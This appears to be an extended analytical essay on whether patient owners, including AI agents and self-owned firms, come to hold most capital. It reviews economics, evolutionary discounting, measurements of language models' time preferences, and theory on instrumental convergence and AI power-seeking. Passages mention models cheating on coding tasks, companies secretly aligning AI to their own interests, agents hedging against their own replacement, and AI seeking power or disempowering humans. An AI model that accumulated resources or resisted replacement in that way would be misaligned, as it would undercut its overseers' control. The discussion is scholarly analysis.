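Ben Thompson doubts that such owners could enforce their claims. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, he finds it odd to imagine that AI with such fantastic abilities would still be under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. He thinks uncontrollable AI is more realistic, and he would expect ideas about property to change considerably if AI did bring abundance. He also asks why it would matter who owns the robots if everyone had all the material goods they wanted. Ownership might not matter much for living standards, but the owners would still decide how most of the world's resources were used.

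A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the LessWrong forum, describes one way property could survive. Companies might get AI to follow published specifications that tell it to serve its users and obey national law. Governments would then ask these systems how to get through the transition safely, nobody would have time to redesign the economy, and money would carry over into the new one. Others reply that current models still cheat on programming tasks, and that a company could secretly align its AI to its own interests at everyone else's expense. The commenter presents the scenario only as a possibility, and the argument seems to support no more than that.

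Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts as "basic math" that extreme inequality follows from the premises, but he thinks several unstated premises are absurd, such as that humans would remain the main holders of capital and make sensible decisions about it in a world of far more capable minds. If AI systems can own property, he expects those that set out to earn the highest returns to end up with everything. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit agrees, arguing that each wave of technology creates new kinds of capital, that AI systems will know sooner than humans which kinds matter, and that the human share could fall to roughly zero without anyone breaking a law. This objection seriously weakens the forecast that today's richest families will inherit the galaxies. It weakens the selection thesis much less, because that thesis holds that the owners with the highest saving and the best returns gain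 share whether or not they are human.

### Whether capital must take everything

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that automation could raise capital's share of income, but argues that the share would reach 100% only under exact conditions. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in every task, or capital would have to keep growing without limit. Unlimited growth requires each new machine to earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward savers for waiting, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, returns must stay above 33% forever. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%. Mowshowitz replies that this analysis assumes away the scenario in question, in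 which machines have already fully replaced labour.

Even if Albrecht is right, patient households can still end up with all the capital. His stopping point is a steady state like Ramsey's, but with a different gain for the owners. In the earlier example with two households, the patient one owned everything but consumed only 29% more than the other. If capital's share of output rises from a third to 80%, the patient household consumes more than three times as much as the other. If capital also loses 30% of its value a year instead of 5%, it consumes only 50% more, because most of what the machines earn goes on replacing them. Obsolescence could therefore keep differences in consumption modest for a long time, even as patient households came to own all the capital.

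Trammell and Patel see a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, as essentially the only way to stop capital from becoming more concentrated. A flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone in equal sums, would only slow this. Albrecht objects that savers who insist on a fixed return after tax will save less until returns recover, and that workers will bear the cost in lower wages. That harm is real while wages matter, but a progressive tax could still change who owns the capital, because it slows the growth of the largest holdings relative to the rest.

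Enforcement may be the bigger difficulty. An investor with equal holdings in two countries might respond to a tax rise in the first by putting all new investment in the second. If capital earns 5% a year, the investor will hold twice as much in the second country as in the first after about a decade. If it earns 100%, a year is enough. The country that attracted the capital might soon outgrow all those trying to punish it.

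Trammell and Patel add that a successful policy would change what selection favours. If governments permanently capped the ratio between the highest income and the median, saving would stop paying off in the long run, and selection could instead favour those who had the most children.

### Imas and Trammell on satiation

Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that human work will keep a substantial share of income, though perhaps a smaller one than today, because richer people spend more on things whose value depends on a human provider. In one of his experiments, where people bid for art prints, being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print by a human artist and 21% to one made with AI. He expects the same preference to support teachers, nurses, therapists and many others.

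Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how strong this effect could be even if people care only a little about human services. In his example, a person's wellbeing is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)),

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can provide up to ten units of wellbeing and humans at most one. But people tire of machine-made goods as these multiply, while each person can never have more than about one unit of human services. With K at 2, human services take 12% of spending. At 5 they take 52%, and at 10 they take 99%.

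The result depends on everyone tiring of what machines can make. A utilitarian who could turn capital into happy artificial minds would always want more of them. Trammell argues that once capital can reproduce itself, one such person could in principle accumulate enough to drive capital's share of all income to 100%.

In the conversation with Patel, Imas answered that preferences don't usually work that way. People accumulate wealth partly to win admiration, he said, and the great industrialists eventually bought things and built libraries. He also suggested that evolution favours a taste for human company, because someone who recoils from replacing friends with machines is more likely to find a partner and have children. Patel replied that this depends on how people reproduce in future.

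Trammell said the argument had combined two separate traits, since someone may prefer a human therapist and still want ever more capital for other purposes, such as exploring the universe. Two people who tire of capital equally quickly will save about equally, whatever they think of therapists. Someone who never tires of it will save more and eventually hold most of the wealth, so that person's spending will determine what the economy produces. Having fewer children might not matter much if the rich could live forever. Imas agreed that living forever would change a great deal. He also accepted that Patel and Trammell would be right about someone who valued accumulation for its own sake. He said "I have nothing to say about that" in response to the possibility that a few such exceptions would be enough.

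Imas mostly describes typical people, but selection for wealth can start from very untypical ones, and high returns help them. Household A of the previous section was less patient than household B but lost interest in extra consumption half as fast. If both lived entirely on capital that earned 30%, A's wealth would grow by 28% a year and B's by 14.5%. A type like A that began with a millionth of the wealth, among owners like B, would hold half of it after about a century. It would have to avoid a dissipation shock throughout that century, and the record of fortunes so far suggests that would not be easy. Imas's argument about reproduction concerns each type's share of the population, which would decide who controls resources only if governments kept dividing wealth more or less equally among people.

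### Firms and probes without human owners

An owner that cannot die or grow bored would avoid many of these shocks. Patel suggested to Imas and Trammell that selection among AI-run firms would favour those that grow, and that a firm with a taste for human services would probably grow more slowly than one that put everything into computing power. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines how such firms might arise after a programmer combines a successful automated investor with a fund that runs itself. Clients send the fund money because no managers take a cut. If corporate governance and labour are also automated, companies could end up controlled only by themselves.

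Patel's extreme case is a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that settles a solar system and uses its material to build more probes. He argued that the probe's ultimate goal hardly matters, because each system it takes gives it the means to take others. It keeps accumulating resources like the saver who always wants more capital, but its behaviour can be explained without human psychology.

Trammell warned that labour's share of income, as statisticians usually count it, might stay high even in a world with such probes. Human workers could then keep receiving most of the recorded income while probes took control of most of the matter and energy. This could happen because gross domestic product, which counts consumption and investment, may not include a probe's offspring. Whether it does depends on whether accountants treat the probe as a person who owns itself.

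## How natural selection sets the rate at which creatures discount the future

The savers in the last two sections had fixed discount rates. Human discount rates presumably evolved, and several economists and biologists have tried to work out what rate natural selection would produce. It is puzzling that a very long process of selection has produced people who are often impatient, since markets reward the most patient owner.

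### Why an early birth is worth more than a late one

If selection favours whoever leaves the most descendants in the long run, it also favours having children earlier, all else equal, because those children can start having their own children sooner. Collins (2013), in *Fisher on the evolution of time preference*, quotes a passage in which the geneticist R. A. Fisher compared a birth to a loan. The child receives a life and repays it in offspring, and the population's growth rate is the interest rate at which the expected repayments equal the loan in value.

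Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, give a simple example. A creature is certain to reach age one and reaches age two with probability p. It divides a stock of food, I, between the two ages, and x units of food yield u(x) offspring. If the population multiplies by λ each period, the type that spreads fastest chooses the x that maximises

u(x) + p·u(I − x)/λ.

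Later offspring count for less because the parent may die before having them, and because each one is a smaller part of a larger population. The yearly discount rate is therefore the death rate plus the population's growth rate. With 2% mortality and 1% growth, a type that postpones births by ten years needs about 35% more of them to match one that doesn't.

The sum of the mortality and population growth rates looks too low to explain how steeply humans discount the future. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, cite estimates that yearly mortality in our evolutionary past ranged from 1% for ten-year-olds to 4% for sixty-year-olds, while population growth averaged roughly zero. Studies of people today have found discount rates as high as 12 to 20%.

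### Passing resources to children

Parents can also give up consumption for their children's benefit. *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (Hansson and Stuart 1990) models this kind of saving under Malthusian conditions, in which population grows until people can only just replace themselves. Each person in the model lives for one period and can leave capital to the next generation. Selection favors the lineage whose habits of work and saving let its environment support the most people. A lineage that saves too little leaves its descendants too poor to raise as many children, while one that saves too much gives up consumption to maintain capital that yields less than its upkeep uses.

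The best saving rate is what economists call the golden rule, which gives every generation the highest consumption that all of them can have. People who follow it act as if they cared about each later generation as much as their own, and their discount rate equals the population's long-run growth rate. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, reports that Hansson and Stuart used European population growth since 1500 to estimate this discount rate at between zero and a few per cent a year. He adds that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires. *Consumption and fitness* points out that the model assumes nobody seizes the savings, an assumption that violence may have made false for much of human history.

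In Hansson and Stuart's model, children are genetic copies of their parents. The anthropologist Alan Rogers accounted for sexual reproduction in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994). Suppose a mother can give up some food now so that her daughter will have more on reaching the mother's present age. If the daughter will then be as wealthy as her mother is now, the same amount of food adds equally to each one's survival and future births. But the daughter has only an even chance of carrying a gene that prompts the gift, so the gene spreads only if she gains more than twice what her mother gives up.

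If a generation lasts T years and the population grows at rate n, the interest rate i at which the gift just breaks even satisfies

e^(iT) = 2e^(nT), so i = (ln 2)/T + n.

The discount rate is 2.4% a year if the population isn't growing and a generation lasts 28.9 years, as it did in Taiwan in 1906. A gift to a grandchild must return four times what the giver gives up, but over two generations, so the yearly rate is the same. Rogers took this as a prediction of the long-term real interest rate and thought it agreed reasonably well with observation.

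Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, support the general approach but show that the 2% figure does not follow. A mother who has a daughter at 20 must wait 20 years for the daughter to reach the same age, so she needs a return of 3.5% a year to break even. A mother who has a daughter at 30 needs only 2.3%, so no single market interest rate can leave both indifferent. At 2%, neither would make the gift, and other transfers, such as food for young children, would determine the interest rate. The value of these transfers depends on how much extra food improves survival at each age.

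Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers values all children of the same age equally, although a child who receives more from its parents is more likely to survive. In their example, his measure leads parents to save too little. The halving of relatedness still matters, but it does not determine a particular interest rate.

Sexual reproduction may make people more patient overall, as it does under plausible conditions in the later model by Robson and colleagues. In that model, parents who share only half their genes with a child keep more food for their own survival. More of them live to the next period, so they have more reason to care about it.

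### Ageing

A reader who commented on Hanson's *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* thinks relatedness is a side issue. The reader argues that a parent spends on a child instead of saving for herself because she would be old by the time she used the savings, and that this would be just as true of a species that reproduced without sex.

Ageing does explain discounting over short delays. In Rogers's calculations, a woman of 20 discounts a benefit five years away at 5.9% a year, largely because her remaining fertile years are running out. But ageing alone doesn't explain discounting over several generations. A creature that aged but produced exact copies of itself could hand its savings to a young copy at full value, as in Hansson and Stuart's model, and a sexual creature that never aged could simply keep its savings. Rogers's long-run rate requires both ageing, which gives a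 parent a reason to hand over her savings, and sex, which halves their value to her at each handover because a child shares only half her genes.

Rogers predicts that young adults discount the future more heavily than their elders. Chu, Chien and Lee (2008), in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, instead predict that the discount rate is U-shaped over a lifetime. It starts high because food eaten early helps a small child grow, and a bigger body can gather more. The rate falls as growth slows, then rises in adulthood as death becomes more likely and each birth takes more energy.

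The evidence on how discounting changes with age is mixed. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026), in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, note that recent meta-analyses found no sizeable effect of age. They offered 596 people aged 20 to 80 hypothetical sums of money and found that discounting fell with age from 35 onwards. That fits Rogers's theory better than the one that predicts a U-shape, though choices about imaginary money test either theory only weakly.

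### Disasters that strike everyone

Robson and Samuelson give another reason why evolved discount rates might exceed mortality plus growth. Droughts and epidemics kill many people at once, which lowers a population's long-run growth. But if a disaster strikes all ages equally, it removes the same fraction of a family's descendants whether their ancestors were born early or late, so it doesn't reduce the advantage of an early birth.

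A population might grow by 2% in an ordinary year, with 2% mortality, but lose nine-tenths of its members about once every 115 years. Selection favours a discount rate of 4%, the sum of growth and mortality in an ordinary year. Adding the long-run averages instead gives 2.8%, because long-run growth is zero and average mortality, including the crashes, is about 2.8%.

This only partly closes the gap. Even if the population grew 3.5% in ordinary years, enough to double every 20 years, and mortality were 4%, the discount rate would be only 7.5%. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, argue more modestly that growth and mortality can explain moderate modern discount rates, and that people may adjust their rates to the conditions they observe.

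### Why lasting organisations save so little

A church or a firm has no limited span of fertile years and no children who share only half its genes, and it can outlive its members by centuries. Hanson's puzzle, introduced in the first section, is why so few such organizations save for the long run even though investment returns have long exceeded economic growth.

High returns are weaker evidence of impatience than Hanson suggests. In the earlier growth model, a household with a curvature of 2 and no discounting would still need a 4% return to keep pace with 2% growth, because it expects to be richer later. But an organisation that wants influence could reinvest everything regardless, so the scarcity of such organisations still needs explaining.

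One of Hanson's explanations is that genes still set the discount rates of the people who run organisations. He notes that a factor of two per generation roughly matches actual returns, though Robson and Szentes's correction makes that match weak evidence. Bad planning and theft could instead explain why groups put their effort into preaching, fertility, prestige and war, since managers find it harder to waste or steal those gains. Hanson favours the view that cultures are still learning to plan, and have found ways to act for the long run in a few areas, such as winning converts and teaching the young, but no general method yet.

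He observes that about 8% of world production goes into projects costing over a billion dollars each, which tend to run late and over budget and usually cost more than they are worth. This is evidence of incompetence more than indifference to the future, so it points to bad planning or slow learning rather than genes. It gives little indication of which of those two is responsible, and the difference matters for his forecast because slow learning may end, but if people are simply bad at long-term planning, the long view may have to wait for non-human planners.

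### The prediction and what would count against it

Hanson made a version of this forecast as early as 1997, when he argued in *Evolved Preferences* that as people pass on information in ways other than sexual reproduction, the longer time horizon of asexual reproduction should prevail. *Long Views Are Coming* extends this to organisations. Predators plan for part of a chase, farmers learned to plan a year ahead, and organisations now manage modest plans over a few years. Hanson expects continued competition to lengthen these horizons until organisations that plan well for the distant future dominate.

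Hanson thinks poor incentives are the main obstacle to long-term planning. A failed five-year plan can wreck its author's career, but the author of a fifty-year plan may have a comfortable career before anyone learns that it failed. He suggests using prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, to hold long-term planners to account. If people still focused on the short term, some organisations might have to operate without tight human control and compete to grow their assets. Hanson admits that he is wary of powerful entities with preferences unlike those of living people, but he fears that ruling them out would leave the future permanently neglected.

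In *Evolution of Impatience*, Levine, Modica and colleagues (2015) describe a case where patience can hurt whoever has it, contrary to what the forecast assumes. Farmers invest in a crop, and sheriffs demand part of the harvest under threat of later punishment. Patient farmers invest more, but they also fear the punishment more, so sheriffs can demand more from them. Suppose output rises with the cube root of investment, and an impatient farmer values the next period half as much as a patient one does. Leaving aside any services the sheriff provides, the impatient farmer harvests 71% as much as the patient one but hands over only 35% as much to the sheriff.

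Under some conditions the population settles into a stable mix that includes impatient farmers, while the sheriffs evolve towards patience. This happens only if sheriffs can see how patient each farmer is. Rivals could often judge how patient an organisation is if it has a large endowment and a published mission, so the model challenges Hanson's forecast wherever threats take few resources to make.

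The forecast has no date, so the scarcity of patient organisations today cannot refute it. It would look wrong if many organisations solved the planning problem, so that their managers kept to the founders' aims and their plans mostly worked, but for centuries still lost wealth to threats, seizure or taxes as fast as they accumulated it. It would also fail if groups that planned no further ahead than anyone else came to dominate by having more children, which is close to what Hanson expects of groups like the Amish.

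A fall in market returns towards the growth rate would be weak evidence that selection favours patient organisations. These organisations would push returns down as they accumulated capital, but so would a general rise in saving that left every group's share of capital unchanged. Researchers would have to track who owned the capital to tell these two causes apart.

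## Whether AI agents would be more patient than humans

Hanson's patient organisations may need non-human planners, and AI agents are the obvious candidates. Rogers's long-run discount rate depends on ageing and sexual reproduction, and AI agents do neither. But they face risks of their own, and measurements of current models' patience conflict.

### Reasons to expect patience

On a mailing list in 1997, Hanson predicted a future of "very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians", meaning agents that copy themselves and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. When another member asked whether sex or mortality made the difference, he answered sex, because an individual's death doesn't harm its lineage if another with the same selected traits takes its place. An AI agent that can copy itself exactly could therefore expect to be switched off tomorrow and still save resources for its copies to use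 in the next century.

Hanson (2003), in *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, cited Blume and Easley's later work and repeated the forecast that our descendants will not discount future consumption if selection determines their preferences. The forecast is about who eventually prevails, so it gives no reason to think that the first AI agents would be patient.

Peter McCluskey objected to the 1997 version. In a message that Hanson quotes, he wrote that DNA could always reproduce asexually but evolved the sexual method, which takes more resources, because it adapts better. AI developers may likewise do best by combining features of several earlier systems. They could in principle copy another system's skills without its goals, which is hard to do with genes. The objection therefore depends on skills being hard to separate from goals, and they may be very hard to separate in models that learn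 both from the same training.

Computers can also store goals more reliably than people can pass them on. A program can copy a file and check every bit, so a written goal could last as long as someone maintains the copies. But a language model's goals lie somewhere in billions of numerical weights, which further training changes, so exact copying preserves them only if no one modifies the model. Hanson himself expected asexual entities to change themselves during their lives, so that their grandchildren could be very different.

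An AI agent could reinvest nearly all its income even if it had an ordinary discount rate, because a program that isn't running needs only storage, while a person has to eat every day. Waiting would still have drawbacks, since idle hardware loses value and a stopped agent cannot guard its property.

Patience is compatible with rapid growth. Hanson's models predict growth that is as fast as possible, and he pointed out that the many patient immortals in science fiction lack it.

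### Replacement risk as a discount rate

Developers replace AI models quickly. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet released within eleven months of each other. It could not finish testing Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google had withdrawn the model.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of replacement each month, and its successor takes over its resources for purposes the agent cares nothing about. The agent has a 90% chance of still being in charge after a month and a 28% chance after a year. It should therefore discount benefits that depend on its being in charge at roughly 120% a year, or 126% with exact compounding. If each successor instead has a chance s of sharing the agent's goals, then

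yearly discount rate ≈ 12 × 10% × (1 − s).

| Chance that each successor shares the agent's goals | Discount rate from replacement | Value now of $100 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 120% | $28 |
| 50% | 60% | $54 |
| 90% | 12% | $89 |
| 99% | 1.2% | $99 |
| 100% | 0% | $100 |

The mother in Rogers's model has an even chance of passing on a gene, but she discounts at only 2.4% a year because her generations are long. An agent with the same even chance of passing on its goals, but a new successor every year, would discount at 69%. To discount at 2%, like the household in the earlier examples, it would need to be about 98% sure that each successor would inherit its goals.

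An agent's risk of being replaced matters only for benefits that depend on who is in charge. An agent that wants a forest can plant trees today, and they will grow whether or not it is still running. If it saves the money to plant more trees later, its successor may spend it on something else. The risk of replacement may therefore lead an agent to spend quickly on things that are hard to undo, which an observer could easily mistake for indifference to the future.

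Rivals give an agent a similar reason to hurry. If a competitor has a 5% chance each month of taking a site first, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the site's value by more than about 5% a month. Having faithful successors does not help, because the rival would hold the site. An agent that values centuries of future use may have the most to lose by waiting, so acting quickly is weak evidence that an agent is impatient.

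Training could also shorten an agent's time horizon. Developers mostly train models on tasks that end within hours or days, and a common method gives each later reward slightly less weight. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. But this discount applies to steps within a task, and a model that learns to finish tasks promptly may not form any settled attitude to the next decade. It might then default to attitudes it learned from human writing.

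### A questionnaire and a second test

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave four models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Psychologists summarise the answers with a number k, which fits the formula

value now = amount / (1 + k × days of delay).

A higher k means more impatience. Two small models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, scored 0.0025 and 0.0016, and a Gemini and a Claude model each scored 0.0016. Human controls in an older study by Kirby and colleagues scored 0.013. By the formula, $100 in 30 days is worth about $95 now to a model with a k of 0.0016 and $72 to the average human control.

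These models are only relatively patient. At a k of 0.0016, $100 in a year is worth $63 today, which implies a required annual return of 58%. The three identical scores also suggest that the scale is coarse, since 27 questions can sort respondents into only a few levels.

A second test reversed the result for the two Qwen models. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and varied the later sum until the model changed its answer. The average k rose to 0.076 for Qwen3-4B and 0.084 for Qwen3-8B, which makes $100 in 30 days worth about $30 today. A few extreme answers raise these averages, but the medians, 0.018 and 0.057, are also above the human figure. The estimate for Qwen3-8B uses only eight of the 27 questions, because on the others the search found no later sum at which the answer changed.

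The models' reasoning does not suggest a stable preference either. When Qwen3-4B had to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, reasoning that money today is available for immediate needs. When told to answer as a heroin user, it chose $47 now over $924 in 160 days but switched at $925, while giving nearly the same argument for taking the money now. Qwen3-8B in the same role chose $54 in 117 days over $54 immediately. Larger models than these may well behave more sensibly.

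### Choices on a user's behalf

Fish and colleagues tested 16 larger models, released between May 2024 and November 2025. They asked each model to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They asked every question 20 times, reversed the order of the options in half the trials, and estimated the yearly interest rate that best matched the choices. Overall rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All models except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.8 out of 1 for consistency, and newer models tended to score higher.

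| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

Several models require the highest rate for the shortest delay. Fish and colleagues suggest that they may be accounting for the hassle of waiting for a payment, which matters more when the gain is small. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview called the extra $5 for waiting a month too little for the mental load. Another possible explanation, which Fish and colleagues credit to earlier researchers, is hyperbolic discounting, the pattern in the formula above, where the yearly rate falls as the delay grows. Psychologists often find this pattern in people.

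The two studies give very different estimates of how much extra money a model requires to wait. Claude 4.5 Opus's rate implies about 50 cents on $100 for a month's wait, while a k of 0.0016 implies $4.80. The questionnaire asked the model to choose for itself and Fish and colleagues asked it to choose for a user, which may explain part of the gap.

A more basic problem with using money to measure patience is that the sensible answer depends on the market interest rate. Someone who can borrow at 5% should take $106 in a year over $100 now, however impatient they are, because they can borrow $100, spend it today, repay $105 next year and keep a dollar. Most of the rates that Fish and colleagues found look like ordinary returns on savings or investments, so the models may just know some finance. Humans do the same sums badly, so the gap between models and people on these questions could reflect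 financial skill as much as patience.

The results show that a successor can differ a lot from its predecessor. The overall rate rose from 5.4% to 11.3% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and fell from 11.4% to 6.9% between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet. The choice of model affected the rate far more than details of the question did. When Fish and colleagues gave the user 36 different names, the model accounted for 98% of the variation in rates. Models therefore vary, as selection requires, but their developers do not reliably pass this trait on to successors. A successor might still share its predecessor's other goals, which these tests do not measure.

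### Models without a consistent discount rate

We can ask how patient a model is only if it discounts delayed rewards at all. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) had several open models choose between sooner and later sums of up to $85, with delays of up to 180 days. They estimated how the chance of choosing the later sum depends on the delay and on the extra money. An agent that discounts should require more extra money to accept a longer delay. Most of the models did not show this pattern, and Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern.

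Qwen3-8B was the clearest exception, but turning its step-by-step reasoning on or off changed the amount it required to wait. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could find a switching point for the same model on only eight questions. Apparently a model can discount consistently in one format and not in another.

Larger models did better in another of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' tests, which offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In some versions the money was needed within one, two or five years, so only the smaller sum would come in time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 chose the smaller sum every time in those versions. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the small Qwen model, mostly picked whichever option was listed first.

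When there was no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year option 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. This is only weak evidence of patience, because even the smallest ten-year sum pays about 18% a year more than the six-month one, so an agent that discounted at 15% a year would still wait for it.

### From answers to conduct

Nobody pays the models in these tests, and a model has no obvious use for $100. A model's answer may reflect what a person would want, what a financial adviser would recommend or what the model predicts an AI would prefer.

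The role a model is told to play can change how patient its answers are. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) gave 12 models a list of choices involving about 20 cents and delays of a few weeks, and asked where in the list they would switch to the later payment. Two models that reason before answering, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, leaned towards later payments when told to act as a finance minister and towards earlier ones when told to imagine a national disaster. Both gave future-oriented answers when told to act as an AI. The paper concludes that these models see themselves as future-oriented, but they may equally be imitating the patient machines of human fiction.

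Developers can also change a model's answers by altering its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and raised the odds of a long-term answer about 3.4-fold. If this works for larger models and for real decisions, an agent's developer or owner could choose how patient the agent is.

Selection would act on what an agent saves over many years, so occasional lapses can outweigh the advantage of a low discount rate. An agent that usually reinvests everything, but once a decade spends half its capital because of a badly worded request, loses about seven percentage points of growth a year. This is more than the gap between most of the models Fish and colleagues tested. A better experiment would give agents their own accounts, let them spend or reinvest over a long period, and vary both their chance of being replaced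 and what would replace them. It would show whether an agent's response to replacement risk matches the calculated one.

### Whose patience matters when an AI manages money

If a fund earns 5% a year and its owner withdraws 4% of its value, the fund grows by about 1% a year, however patient its manager is. An AI manager's own discount rate matters only for decisions that the owner leaves to it.

Current models seem to apply an owner's discount rate if they know it. Fish and colleagues told 15 of their models that the user wanted choices consistent with a particular interest rate, between 1% and 20%. The models chose correctly 94% to 100% of the time, even though the amounts offered were close to the point where the right answer changes. Verbal instructions worked less well in Mazyaki and colleagues' tests, where only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini shifted strongly when told to be future-oriented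 or present-oriented. GPT-4o tended to shift in the wrong direction. Most of the models in those tests were older or smaller, so the difference may not last.

Few owners will state a discount rate, and when they don't, the model's default applies. GPT-5 mini would probably choose $150 in five years over $100 now, a return of about 8% a year, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview would probably take the $100. If everyone used the same model, its default could raise or lower total saving without moving wealth from one owner to another. Owners' shares of wealth would shift if patient owners chose managers that reinvest and impatient owners chose managers that pay out.

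AI managers could therefore strengthen selection for patience without being patient themselves. If an owner already wanted to save for centuries, a competent and faithful AI manager would remove two of the obstacles to patient organisations, bad planning and theft. The manager's own discount rate would be decisive only if nobody could withdraw the money or replace the manager, as in a fund that owns itself.

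## Resource-seeking from reasoning and from selection

Agents can come to accumulate resources through reasoning or through selection. They can work out that resources would help them reach their goals. Or they can have a habit of acquiring and reinvesting resources, whatever its cause, and the habit spreads because agents that have it grow faster.

### Resources as a means to almost any goal

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show "drives", including a drive to gain resources, unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue things such as survival and resources, because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.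 Bostrom found the word "drive" misleading, since people file tax returns without feeling any drive to file them. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to count grains of sand would want computers only because they helped it count.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of the thesis for agents that move between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always follow the best possible plan. It defines power as how well an agent could do, on average, across many possible goals. Suppose an agent must either shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it could stay. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 1/2 on average and the better of the two places 2/3.

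The proof works by swapping rewards. If any assignment of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a place in the room makes the room the best choice. So at least half of the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states must favour the room. In this example, a very patient agent would choose shutdown in only a third of cases. An agent that cared only about its next reward would have no reason to prefer the room, because the doorway is no more likely than shutdown to have a high reward.

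Turner and colleagues only conjectured that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorems from perfect planners to many other decision procedures that can be aimed at different goals.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a mixed verdict. If one option lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose it. But real options are rarely so easy to compare. For example, if there are ten possible outcomes, one option might let the agent rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. A second option might let it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. An agent that would be happy with every outcome but one does better with the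 first option, which gives it a 100% chance of an outcome it likes rather than 92%, while an agent that wants only one particular outcome does better with the second, which gives it a 25% chance rather than 11%. We cannot say which option an agent is likely to prefer without knowing something about its goals.

Tarsney concludes that power is a convergent goal in some senses, but that this is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be of little use for predicting behavior in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky.

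In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may find something useful and still not be willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He also argues that the number of states, which Turner and colleagues' theorem relies on, is a poor guide to what real agents will want. If engineers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep, the theorem would imply that most goals favour counting sheep for ever. But a sophisticated agent would presumably see that this is much like being switched off.

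An agent that wants to keep its options open may not need to take power from people. Thorstad cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans could close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

### Selection without foresight

In the population version, no agent needs to understand why resources are useful. If agents differ in how much they acquire and reinvest, and these habits persist, those that acquire more will make up more of the later population. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of a bacterium that changes direction whenever it senses less food, until it is heading towards more. It behaves this way because bacteria that found more food left more descendants. Similarly, a firm that reinvests its earnings because its founder hates paying dividends will outgrow an equally profitable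 firm that pays out half, even if the founder never thought about growth.

Suppose all agents start with equal holdings and earn 5% a year. One per cent of them reinvest everything, while the rest reinvest half and consume the other half. The first group's wealth grows at 5% and the second group's at 2.5%, so after t years the first group's share is

share = 1 / (1 + 99e^(−0.025t)).

This comes to about 3% after 50 years, 11% after 100, 50% after 184 and 99% after 368. The first group's reason for reinvesting makes no difference, as with the miser in the first section.

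### What each route requires

| | Reasoning | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent needs | A goal that resources would serve, and the foresight to see this | A tendency to acquire and reinvest, for any reason |
| Other agents | None | A population whose members differ |
| Persistence | The agent keeps its goal until it can use the resources | Agents keep the tendency or pass it on |
| Time | As long as it takes to form and carry out a plan | Centuries, at the growth rates above |
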